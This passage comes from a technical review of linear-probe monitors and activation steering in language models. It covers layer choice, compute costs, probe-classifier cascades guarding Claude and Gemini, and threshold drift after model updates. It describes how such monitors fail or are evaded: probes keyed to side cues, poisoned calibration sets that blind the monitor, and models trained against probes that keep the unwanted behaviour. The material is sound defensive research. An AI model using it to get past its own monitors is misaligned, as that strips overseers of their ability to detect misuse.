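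A failed check is harder to interpret, particularly if the researcher removes the direction at only one layer. Later layers may add the same information back, or another direction may also produce the behavior. Refusal, for example, doesn't seem to depend on any single layer. Removing the direction at every layer is therefore a better test, although it can damage unrelated behavior and needs a control with random directions.

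A monitor can be useful without passing this check. A probe that relies on a side cue, such as formal wording, can still catch lies as long as the cue accompanies them. It becomes unreliable if the cue disappears, for example because the model learns to lie in casual language. A developer who plans to steer along the probe's direction has more reason to run the check, since a high AUROC and successful steering could both result from such a cue rather than from the model's representation of lying.

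## Why can a layer be readable but hard to steer?

Steering can fail at a layer where a probe works well for at least four possible reasons. The model may already have determined its output, later layers may undo the change, the model may not use the information that the probe reads, or the steering vector may point in a direction that suits detection better than steering. The last explanation has the strongest support, but it concerns two directions at the same layer, so it can't by itself explain why the same kind of vector works at one layer and fails at another.

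### The output may already be settled

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding step to an earlier layer's activation to show how close a model is to choosing its next word. This step scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the token's own vector with the activation. If the activation is (3, 4), a token with the vector (1, 1) scores 7 and a token with the vector (2, 0) scores 6. Repeating this at every layer shows where a token rises to the top of the ranking. A layer may hold information in a form that only later layers turn into words, so a low rank doesn't mean the information is missing.

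Wang and colleagues measured the rank of the words for joy, anger and sadness at each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in 90 runs. The target word's median rank was on the order of 10,000 up to layer 22, then rose to first or second at layer 23. Steering had its largest effect at layer 19, and the emotion probe reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20. They conclude that steering works best when the emotion is already clear in the activations but the model has not yet selected a word.

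The order of layers 19 and 20 is uncertain, because steering peaked at layer 18 when it was weaker and at layer 20 when it was stronger. The gap between the steering peak and layer 23, where the word emerges, is clearer. Wang and colleagues had predicted a gap of at most four layers. A peak at layer 19 just meets that limit, while a peak at layer 18 would have missed it.

A late change also has fewer ways to affect the text. It can influence the processing of later tokens only through attention in the remaining layers. After the last layer, no attention remains, so an added vector can only change the scores of possible next tokens.

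Wang and colleagues express the idea as a formula with two factors, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

steer(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, Lmax − L − τ)

Here probe(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, and Lmax is the number of the last layer. Steering has an effect only if the accuracy is above θ and more than τ layers remain after layer L. The table applies the formula to made-up accuracies, with θ = 0.50, τ = 0 and Lmax = 27.

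| Layer | Probe accuracy | Accuracy above θ | Layers remaining | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 17 | 0.34 |
| 18 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 9 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 27 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The probe is most accurate at layer 27, but steering there has no predicted effect because no layers remain.

With θ = 0.54 and τ = 0, the formula predicts that steering Qwen2.5-Omni works best at layer 20, which matches the peak measured at the higher strength. With θ = 0.24 and τ = 14, it predicts a peak at layer 16 for Phi-4-Multimodal, one layer after the measured peak. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, it predicts layer 10, but the measured peak is at layer 19.

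The two successes are weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best θ and τ separately for each model, and it isn't hard to match one peak with two adjustable numbers. The fitted values also differ widely, since steering needs more than 14 remaining layers in Phi-4 but only one in Qwen. The nine-layer miss is hard to interpret too, because MiniCPM barely responded to steering. A better test would fit θ and τ on one emotion and predict the peak for another.

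Sadeghi and Becker's results are harder to fit to the formula. At layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, with three layers remaining, probes detect both truthfulness and sentiment well. Yet steering has almost no effect on truthfulness at this layer, while its effect on sentiment is strongest here. The formula could account for both results only with a different τ for each concept.

One explanation is that the sentiment test measures only the next word, which a vector added at a late layer can change directly, whereas favoring a fixed list of words isn't enough to make an answer true. If so, there may be layers where steering can still change an answer's wording but not its content. But late steering also reduced false refusals in the SCANS experiments, which measured whole replies. Those experiments steered the entire last third of the model, so some of the steered layers may come before the output is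 settled.

### Later layers may undo the change

The clearest reported case of a steering change fading is in *Stories in Space*, where Llama-3.1-8B rated how happy or sad short stories were from 0 to 10. Steering a single layer along a probe's weights had no lasting effect, but steering layers 7 to 14 together did. The researchers attribute the fading to self-repair, meaning that later layers corrected the change.

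Two facts make it less certain that later layers correct unusual changes. First, pushing an activation along a probe's weights always raises that probe's score, whatever the rest of the model does. Probes at later layers have different weights, so their scores can return to normal even if the added vector is still in the residual stream. Second, steering a single layer with a difference of means did change the ratings, and later layers should have corrected that change too if they corrected any unusual change. The probe's weights may have been a poor steering direction, which eight repeated pushes made up for.

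Later layers can restore information that a researcher has removed. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this in BERT, an older 12-layer model trained to fill in missing words. To remove a property such as part of speech, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect it, removed the directions that the classifier used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier could beat guessing the most common label. They then ran the model's remaining layers and trained new classifiers to detect the property there.

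Removing part-of-speech information at one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of new probes by only 6 to 13 percentage points. Removing it at a later layer lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. But when BERT was predicting a hidden word, probes on later layers were only 33% to 42% accurate after removal at layer 2, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common label.

This kind of recovery can happen without a mechanism that detects damage. The method removes only the information a linear classifier can use, and ordinary processing in later layers may turn the remaining traces back into a linear form. Steering adds something instead of removing it, so these experiments show only that later layers can reverse some kinds of change.

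A steered model can also correct itself in the text it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them toward an unrelated subject. They took the steering directions mostly from sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of them active at a time. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by describing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation.

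Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of its steered responses, and in 3.8% of all responses the new attempt was better than the old one. The other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did this in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses.

Reading the off-topic words is enough to make the model restart, even if it doesn't detect the added vector. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic text to an unsteered copy of the model as the start of its own answer. The copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. In the same comparison, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and 50% of its corrections succeeded.

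Why the model stays on topic after correcting itself is harder to explain, because the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of the rest of the steered answer in 447 cases. The average score was 9 with no text to continue from, 55 after the model's own correction, and 30 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the correction. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might explain the rest, or the model might be counteracting the vector internally.

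These results are weak evidence about why some layers are harder to steer than others. Llama's restart rates above come from one layer, 33 of 80, which McKenzie and colleagues chose because steering there gave higher-quality results. The model recovers over many tokens, while the same steering is applied to each new token. The researchers also steered toward irrelevant subjects rather than safety behaviors. A developer who steers a large model should still check for restarts in long replies, particularly if the prompt includes an instruction to stay on track, since such an instruction raised Llama's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%.

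### The model may not use the information

The layers after a probe may not use the information it detects. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing the directions that encoded a property at BERT's last layer and measuring how well the model still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After removing random directions |
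|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

When BERT could see the word it had to predict, probes detected phrase boundaries far better than the 59% that guessing would achieve, but removing the boundary information did not lower BERT's prediction accuracy. When the word was hidden, removing this information lowered accuracy by about 1 point, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT therefore seems to make little, if any, use of phrase boundaries at the last layer.

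The model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. With hidden words, removing these boundaries did the most damage at layers 5 to 7. Because information stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it, a probe near the output can detect something the model has finished using. Steering along the probe's direction would then have little effect, however well the probe works. This could explain why truthfulness remains easy to detect in late layers where steering it does almost nothing, but researchers would have to remove the truthfulness direction at those layers to find out.

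Changes can also work at layers where the information doesn't seem to be. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then copied activations from a clean run back in at one group of layers at a time. They measured how much of the lost probability returned:

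tracing effect = (P with restored activations − P with noise) / (P in the clean run − P with noise)

Suppose the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle" with probability 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some activations brings the probability back to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.5.

Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of one layer so that the model gave a chosen false answer instead. Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger, though they should have if it helps to edit a fact where it is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

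These figures make the case look somewhat stronger than it is, because nearly every edit worked. The average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and measures of success. Editing weights is different from steering, so the study doesn't directly show how to choose a steering layer. It does show that a layer can be a good place to change an answer even when tests that locate the fact point to a different layer.

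### The vector may point in the wrong direction

Even at one layer, the direction that best separates two groups of examples usually differs from the direction of Δμ, the difference between the groups' mean activations. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the activations scatter within each group and which of their components vary together. For simplicity, suppose both groups have the same Σ.

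A linear probe gives each activation the score w·h. The average scores of the two groups differ by w·Δμ, and the scores within each group have a variance of w·Σw. A good probe has a large difference between the averages relative to the scatter, so the best w maximizes

(w·Δμ)² / (w·Σw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δμ = k·Σw, where k = (w·Δμ) / (w·Σw)

The number k changes only the length of w, not its direction. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ therefore gives

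w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

If the activations in each group follow a normal distribution, no other score has a higher AUROC. The result equals the difference of means only in special cases, such as when the activations scatter equally in every direction.

Take activations of two numbers, with Δμ = (2, 1) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The best probe is then (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The first number differs more between the groups, but it's so noisy that the probe relies mainly on the second. The cosine similarity of the two directions is

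(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 4) / (√5 × √16.25) ≈ 0.55

which is an angle of about 56 degrees. The table compares them for normally distributed activations, starting from a group without the property whose average is (0, 0). Both pushes have a length of √5, the distance between the two averages.

| Direction | AUROC as a probe | Where the push moves the average |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, (0.5, 4) | 0.94 | (0.28, 2.22) |
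| Difference of means, (2, 1) | 0.81 | (2, 1), the average with the property |

Steering along the probe barely changes the first number and pushes the second far past its target. The standard deviation is 0.5, so a value of 2.22 is rare even among examples with the property.

The derivation proves only which detector is best. How well a direction steers depends on how later layers use each number. The probe direction has 14% of the effect of the difference of means if later layers respond only to the first number, and more than twice the effect if they respond only to the second. Experiments are needed to find out which case is closer to real models.

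Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the two extremes by adding a constant λ to the variances:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. As λ grows, the result moves from the best probe in the derivation toward the difference of means. In the example, setting λ to the average variance, 2.125, raises the cosine from 0.55 to 0.90. Researchers usually have fewer examples than the thousands of numbers in a real activation, so Σ has no inverse and some correction of this kind is necessary anyway.

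At 44% depth, probing worked best with λ near the average variance, while steering worked best with λ at least ten times as large. Much of this difference can be explained if only the part of the push along the difference of means changes the behavior. In that case, a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the difference of means, pushed 1.3 times as hard for the same side effect, should have about 39% of the full effect (0.3 × 1.3). Across the 14 directions, such predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00, though individual values could be well off. For the truthfulness probe in Llama, the predicted share was 38% and the measured share was 21%.

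Despite the mismatch, some probes work well as steering vectors. The best probe for whether a model can answer a question steered 73% to 100% as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment, the range was 76% to 100% when the probe and the steering used different texts, but only 22% to 54% when they used the same ones. In one test of truthfulness in Gemma-3-12B, the probe steered 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means, mainly because the difference of means worked poorly there.

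A developer who has only a probe can estimate a better steering vector by multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance. In the example, this turns (0.5, 4) back into (4 × 0.5, 0.25 × 4) = (2, 1). The conversion is exact only for the ideal probe in the derivation, and probes trained on few examples can differ considerably from that ideal.

A probe's weights and the difference of means can point in different directions within a single layer, so a mismatch between them is not evidence that reading and steering work best at different layers. If a study steers along the probe's weights and the angle between the two directions changes with depth, steering will seem to fail at the layers where the angle is largest, even if steering along the difference of means would work there.

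### How to tell the explanations apart

The following tests could distinguish between the four explanations if run on the same model, behavior and layer, with the side effect held constant.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is settled | Use the logit lens to compare prompts whose answers emerge at early and late layers | Steering stops working at earlier layers on the prompts whose answers emerge early |
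| Later layers undo the change | Track the added vector through the later layers and add back whatever they remove | The vector shrinks, and adding it back restores the effect |
| The model doesn't use the information | Remove the direction at this layer and every later one | Probes can no longer detect the property, but the behavior continues |
| The direction is wrong | Steer with the difference of means instead of the probe's weights | Steering works at the same layer |

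The logit lens test needs answers that a few words can identify, so it would suit factual questions better than sycophancy or deception.

Sadeghi and Becker's data suggest that a better direction could recover part of the steering effect lost in later layers of Qwen3.5-9B, but apparently none in Gemma-3-12B. In Qwen, the effect of steering truthfulness with the difference of means falls from 0.600 at layer 14 to 0.121 at layer 20. A direction chosen on separate questions was 2.4 times as strong at layer 20, which would bring the effect to roughly half of its peak. In Gemma, directions chosen this way did worse than the difference of means from layer 27 onward. The rest of the loss could occur because the output is already settled, because later layers undo the change, or because the model no longer uses the information.

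## How many layers should a monitor read, and what does it cost?

A linear probe usually detects more when it reads several layers, and this adds almost no computation. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the model it monitors, while Google's reads one layer in the middle. Reading extra layers takes fewer resources than running the second classifier that checks whatever the probe flags, or keeping the probe working when the main model changes.

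### One layer or all of them?

Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector at each token and trained a linear probe on it to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested the probe at a 0.1% false positive rate on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get such help. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers consistently let more attacks through.

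This result is stronger evidence for reading many layers than SIREN's gain of about 8 F1 points, because the threshold is close to one a real product would use. But the attacks came from a fixed collection, so the result doesn't show how much the extra layers would help against people trying to evade this probe. Liu and colleagues found that different disguises weaken detection at different depths. That may explain why reading more layers helped, since a probe that reads every layer can still use the ones a disguise doesn't affect.

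Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found a similar gain for TACIT, a detector that judges records of agents using tools. Combining layers raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe records) from 80.7% to 86.2% on Qwen3-4B and from 81.6% to 85.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging the scores of several probes did almost as well, at 85.4% and 85.1%, so the method of combining them seems to matter little. On benchmarks left out of training, combining layers still helped, but the scores fell to 65.7% and 63.5%.

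For Google's probes against cyber misuse, Kramár and colleagues read a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash and focused on pooling, or how to combine scores across tokens, because prompts can be up to a million tokens long. Averaging over that many tokens hides a short harmful request. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, compared with −1 if all the tokens were harmless.

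Taking the highest score avoids this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise that computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares results from a single layer on long prompts.

| Pooling rule | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% |
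| Weighted average over all tokens | 88% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The weighted average also works if the training data include long prompts, but training on them took 22 times as much compute. For long inputs, the pooling rule matters more than any difference between neighboring layers in the earlier sweeps.

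These results don't show that one layer is enough, because Kramár and colleagues didn't compare their probes with all-layer probes, which they list as a limitation. Their selected probe also passes each activation through a small neural network, and nonlinear classifiers tend to depend less on the choice of layer than linear ones do. A developer with a linear probe therefore has more reason to add layers. Reading a few layers spread across the model, as the six-layer probes in *Telling FIBS* do, takes less compute than reading all of them and could be tested first.

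### What does each extra layer cost?

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. A probe on L layers with d numbers each therefore needs about 2Ld operations per token. A language model with N parameters needs about 2N, excluding the part of attention that grows with text length. The table applies these formulas to Llama-3.1-8B, where L is 32 and d is 4,096.

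| Component | Operations per token | Share of the main model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| Probe on all 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.0016% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 2 billion | 12.5% |
| Main model | 16 billion | 100% |

The all-layer probe uses 32 times as much arithmetic as the single-layer one, but still only about 1/7,600 as much as the small classifier.

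Cunningham and colleagues make the same point with a probe on Gemma 3 27B. They estimate that the probe takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a classifier built on Gemma 3 4B. Their estimate assumes that Gemma 3 27B has 46 layers, but it has 62. With the correct number, the classifier would still take more than 10,000 times as many operations as the probe.

Monitoring can take significant compute when a developer runs many monitors. *GateWatch* (2026) argues that probes with a weight for every number in the activation are expensive to deploy many at a time. But a hundred linear probes that each read every layer would add only about 0.16% to the compute needed to run Llama-3.1-8B. A hundred copies of the 12.6-million-parameter network that Khatri and colleagues used would add about 16% if they ran at every token.

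Counting operations leaves out the time it takes to move data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured the delay and memory use from copying one layer's activations out of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Copying added no measurable delay with one conversation at a time and 0.067% with eight, and it took 4 to 41 mebibytes of memory, depending on the length of the text. These figures exclude the probe itself, and copying every layer would move far more data.

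The low compute requirement also depends on the main model having already processed the text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out that scoring text from elsewhere takes a full pass through the model. A probe on Llama's activations adds almost no compute when it monitors Llama's own conversations, but monitoring another model's conversations requires running Llama on them too.

### Why do developers disagree about storing activations?

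Memory matters more when training a probe than when using it. In a live conversation, a linear probe can score each activation and then discard it. During training, a developer may want to keep the activations to try many probes on them.

Storing one layer's activations from Llama-3.1-8B takes about 8 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, and storing all 32 layers takes 262 kilobytes. For 70,000 training texts of 1,000 tokens each, one layer takes 573 gigabytes and all 32 take 18 terabytes.

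The two companies give opposite advice on whether to store activations. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them to disk, because it makes testing new probe designs much faster. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing them during training, because moving them out of the processor's fast memory takes far longer than regenerating them. Kramár and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the number of layers each team reads.

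Averaging over the tokens before saving would shrink the single-layer data from 573 gigabytes to about 0.6. But the developer would then have to run the texts through the model again to test other pooling rules.

### When does stopping early save compute?

A probe at layer 22 of a 36-layer model doesn't use the last 14 layers. If the model only serves as a guard, the developer can delete those layers and save about 39% (14/36) of the compute in each forward pass.

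TACIT runs the record of an agent's actions through an unmodified copy of Qwen3-4B and reads the result from the model's activations. Jiao and Anderson found that a single-layer probe did best at layer 22, with a validation score of 80.9%, compared with 79.0% at the final layer. The version that combines layers scored 85.3% using the first 22 layers and 86.2% using all 36. The 0.9-point difference is within the margin of error, so the last 14 layers add little.

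TACIT is also faster than guard models that generate a written verdict. It took 40 milliseconds per record, compared with 53 for AgentDoG, which generates two tokens, and 215 for Qwen3Guard, which generates 13 on average. The 39% saving would come on top of this, but it was calculated from the number of layers rather than measured.

Stopping the forward pass at the probe's layer saves almost no compute when the monitored model has to answer anyway. Attention in the later layers uses what those layers computed for the prompt's tokens, so the model must run the whole prompt through every layer before it can answer, even if a probe has already read the activations at layer 22.

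The exception is a prompt that the monitor blocks. If the monitor blocks 0.05% of prompts and skips 39% of the forward pass for each, it saves about 0.02% of the compute spent on prompts. Blocking also saves the compute needed to write the answer, but a prompt monitor at any depth saves this compute.

A shortened guard still runs 22 layers of a second model, so it takes far more compute than a probe on the agent's own activations. But it can monitor agents whose activations the developer can't access. For example, one of the TACIT benchmarks includes records from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini.

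### Retraining a copy of the last layer

Developers can also use something between a probe and a separate classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, copied the last layer of a Claude model and trained the copy to classify prompts. The copy starts from activations the main model has already computed, and the main model doesn't change.

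In their early experiments, linear probes worked well up until the final layer. This suggested that a classifier could branch off very late and still have the information it needs. That fits the layer sweeps on open models, where late layers lost only a point or two.

The classifiers had to detect requests for information about biological weapons. The score was the average detection rate across false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced so that strict thresholds count as much as loose ones. Anthropic keeps the models' dimensions confidential, so the compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative.

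| Detector | Extra compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier that costs 0.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a classifier that costs 25% |

Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. The retrained layer needs an added question at the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information. This question probably accounts for most of the 4.25% overhead, since a probe that uses the same question has an overhead of 3%.

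Some of the test attacks came from people trying to defeat a different system. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes and retrained layers could do worse against people who attack them directly.

### How do cascades reduce the cost?

In a cascade, a cheap detector screens everything and sends only suspicious cases to an expensive one. The average cost is

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

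where f is the share of traffic that reaches the second stage. With a probe that costs 0.1% of the main model, a classifier that costs 25% and f = 5.5%, the total is 0.1 + 0.055 × 25 ≈ 1.5%, instead of 25% for running the classifier on everything.

More than 90% of that cost comes from the classifier, so developers can save money by reading more layers if this lets the probe escalate less traffic. If a probe that read fewer layers had to escalate 8% of traffic to catch the same attacks, the total cost would rise to 2.1%. That increase is hundreds of times the cost of the extra layers' arithmetic in the Llama example.

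In Anthropic's final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the all-layer probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When the score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also scores the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Given the 0.05% refusal rate, fewer than one in a hundred escalations would have led to a refusal. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

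| System | Relative compute | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

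The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade without a probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The evidence that the probe did more than reduce compute is weaker. Anthropic's later version of the first-generation design refused 0.073% of traffic, down from 0.38% for the original, and both exchange-based systems without probes refused less than the final one. The lower vulnerability rate could be due to chance. At the previous cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, which is not much more than the one found.

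Human testers may also miss attacks that automated systems find. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system for attacking three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human attempt on all eight questions for every generation, within 24 to 48 hours.

A low average refusal rate can hide a higher rate for some users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic more recently cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though those false alarms may have had nothing to do with probes.

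Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe alone classifies a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if its score is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the prompts in between. Kramár and colleagues found that the cascade could give lower error than using Flash for every prompt, at about 1/50 of the cost, although the margins of error are wide.

A cascade can beat both of its parts because they make different mistakes. Google's selected probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. On harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. But in any cascade, the second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage confidently classifies as harmless.

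Anthropic has since added a monitor that uses the model's full depth. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude judges each conversation after it responds. The model's intermediate results are still in memory, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few output tokens. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That false positive rate is 20 times the probe cascade's refusal rate, so self-assessment is better suited to choosing conversations for review than to refusing requests. Anthropic uses it alongside its other defenses.

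### How soon can a monitor raise a flag?

The choice of layer has little effect on how long a monitor waits for its reading. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned above, a full pass took about 26 milliseconds, so reading halfway through instead of at the end would save at most about 13 milliseconds.

The pooling rule matters more for a monitor that reads a response as the model writes it. A common choice is the exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average:

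new average = α × new score + (1 − α) × old average

Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.9, and the token scores jump from 0 to 1 when harmful content begins. The average rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.94, so the monitor flags the text at the fourth token. A plain average over the last 16 tokens would take 15 tokens to pass the threshold. At 26 milliseconds per token, the delays are about 0.1 and 0.4 seconds.

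Averaging scores over several tokens adds some delay, which is worth accepting because a single token can score high by accident. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe with plain averages over different numbers of tokens, and about 16 worked best. When they run the probe, they use an exponential average instead, which stores only one number between tokens.

A prompt monitor can flag a prompt before the model writes anything. In a cascade, the second classifier adds delay only for the traffic that the probe escalates. A probe can score a response as the model writes it, while a separate classifier lags behind the text by at least one of its own forward passes. Self-assessment begins after the response is complete, so it can't stop that response, though it can lead to action against the account.

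### What happens when the model is updated?

A probe's weights and threshold are fitted to one version of a model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when a developer updates the model but leaves the probe unchanged. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and made 18 before-and-after comparisons across 16 public model updates.

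The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the earlier example of a service with a million harmless requests a day, that increase would raise false alarms from 10,000 to about 151,000. Yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checks only AUROC after an update would miss the problem.

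The repair takes little work and no new labels. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold again brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

The stored prompts need protection from tampering, however. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. If someone adds ten harmful prompts that score very high, those prompts take all ten places and raise the threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, the monitor then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

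If the update has made harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate, resetting the threshold can't help, and the developer has to retrain the probe. The labeled texts can be reused, but they have to be run through the new model because any saved activations come from the old one. Training is quick. TACIT's single probe on Qwen3-4B took 0.36 hours to train, including the pass over the data.

Retraining the probe is particularly important if the developer has used its score to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behavior continues. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) aims to reduce the need for retraining by describing each activation relative to a fixed set of reference examples, so that one probe can work on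 several models.

A separate classifier that reads only text avoids most of this work, because its input doesn't depend on the main model's activations. It costs more to run but less to maintain, so it could be the better choice for a small service that changes models often.

The best layer can also change, particularly when the developer moves to a different model family. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) used a fixed rule to pick a middle layer in six models. That layer was the best one in Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss and Gemma-4. It scored 0.04 AUROC below the best layer in two Nemotron models and 0.08 below it in Qwen3.5, where early layers worked best. A developer who switches from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 and retrains the probe at the same relative depth could therefore end up with a considerably weaker probe. A probe that reads every layer avoids this choice,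 but after a switch it needs new weights for every layer.

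## Can a monitor at one layer trigger an intervention at another?

A monitor at any layer can switch on steering at any other layer. If the steered layer comes after the monitored one, steering can start in the same pass through the model. Otherwise, steering has to wait for the next token, or the model has to process the prompt again.

Most published methods avoid this delay by steering at the monitored layer or later. In their developers' tests, these methods often cut harmful answers by more than half. Their effect on harmless requests is less certain, because the trigger can work well on one set of harmless prompts and badly on another.

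### What can a reading at layer 20 still change?

A 32-layer model might have a probe after layer 20 and a steering vector that works best after layer 8. The model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, one layer at a time, so every prompt token has passed through the first 20 layers by the time the probe produces a score. It is then too late to steer after layer 8 in that pass, but the developer can still steer layers 21 to 32 for the whole prompt, which is early enough to affect the first word of the reply.

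The developer's other options depend on the model's stored computations. At each layer, attention stores a key vector and a value vector for every token, so the model can use them when processing later tokens without processing the earlier text again.

Steering can start with the next token. The model finishes the prompt and picks the first token of its reply without steering. When it processes that token, steering changes the token's vector after layer 8, so the second token of the reply is the first that can change. The prompt's keys and values remain unsteered, so in layers 9 to 32 the steered token still attends to an unsteered version of the request, which could weaken the effect. Steered tokens add steered keys and values, but after a 1,000-token prompt and 100 tokens of reply, these make up only about 9% of the total.

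Alternatively, the model can process the prompt again with steering on. The keys and values of layers 1 to 8 are still correct, but the model has to replace those of layers 9 to 32. If the developer saved every token's vector after layer 8, the model can restart there and repeat only 24 of the 32 layers, which adds about 75% to the compute for that prompt. Without the saved vectors, the model has to repeat all 32 layers, which adds 100%. A monitor that flags 1% of prompts would raise the average compute for processing prompts by at most 1%, but users whose prompts are flagged would wait up to twice as long for the first word.

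The developer can use less compute by rerunning only the last prompt token from layer 9 onward. Steering then affects the first word of the reply, but the other prompt tokens keep their unsteered keys and values. If the monitor flags a reply partway through, the developer also has to decide whether to delete what the model has already written.

Published methods place the monitor and the steering as follows:

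| Method | Where it reads | Where it steers |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | One early layer, usually 7 or 8 | Later layers, such as 17 to 24 of 32 |
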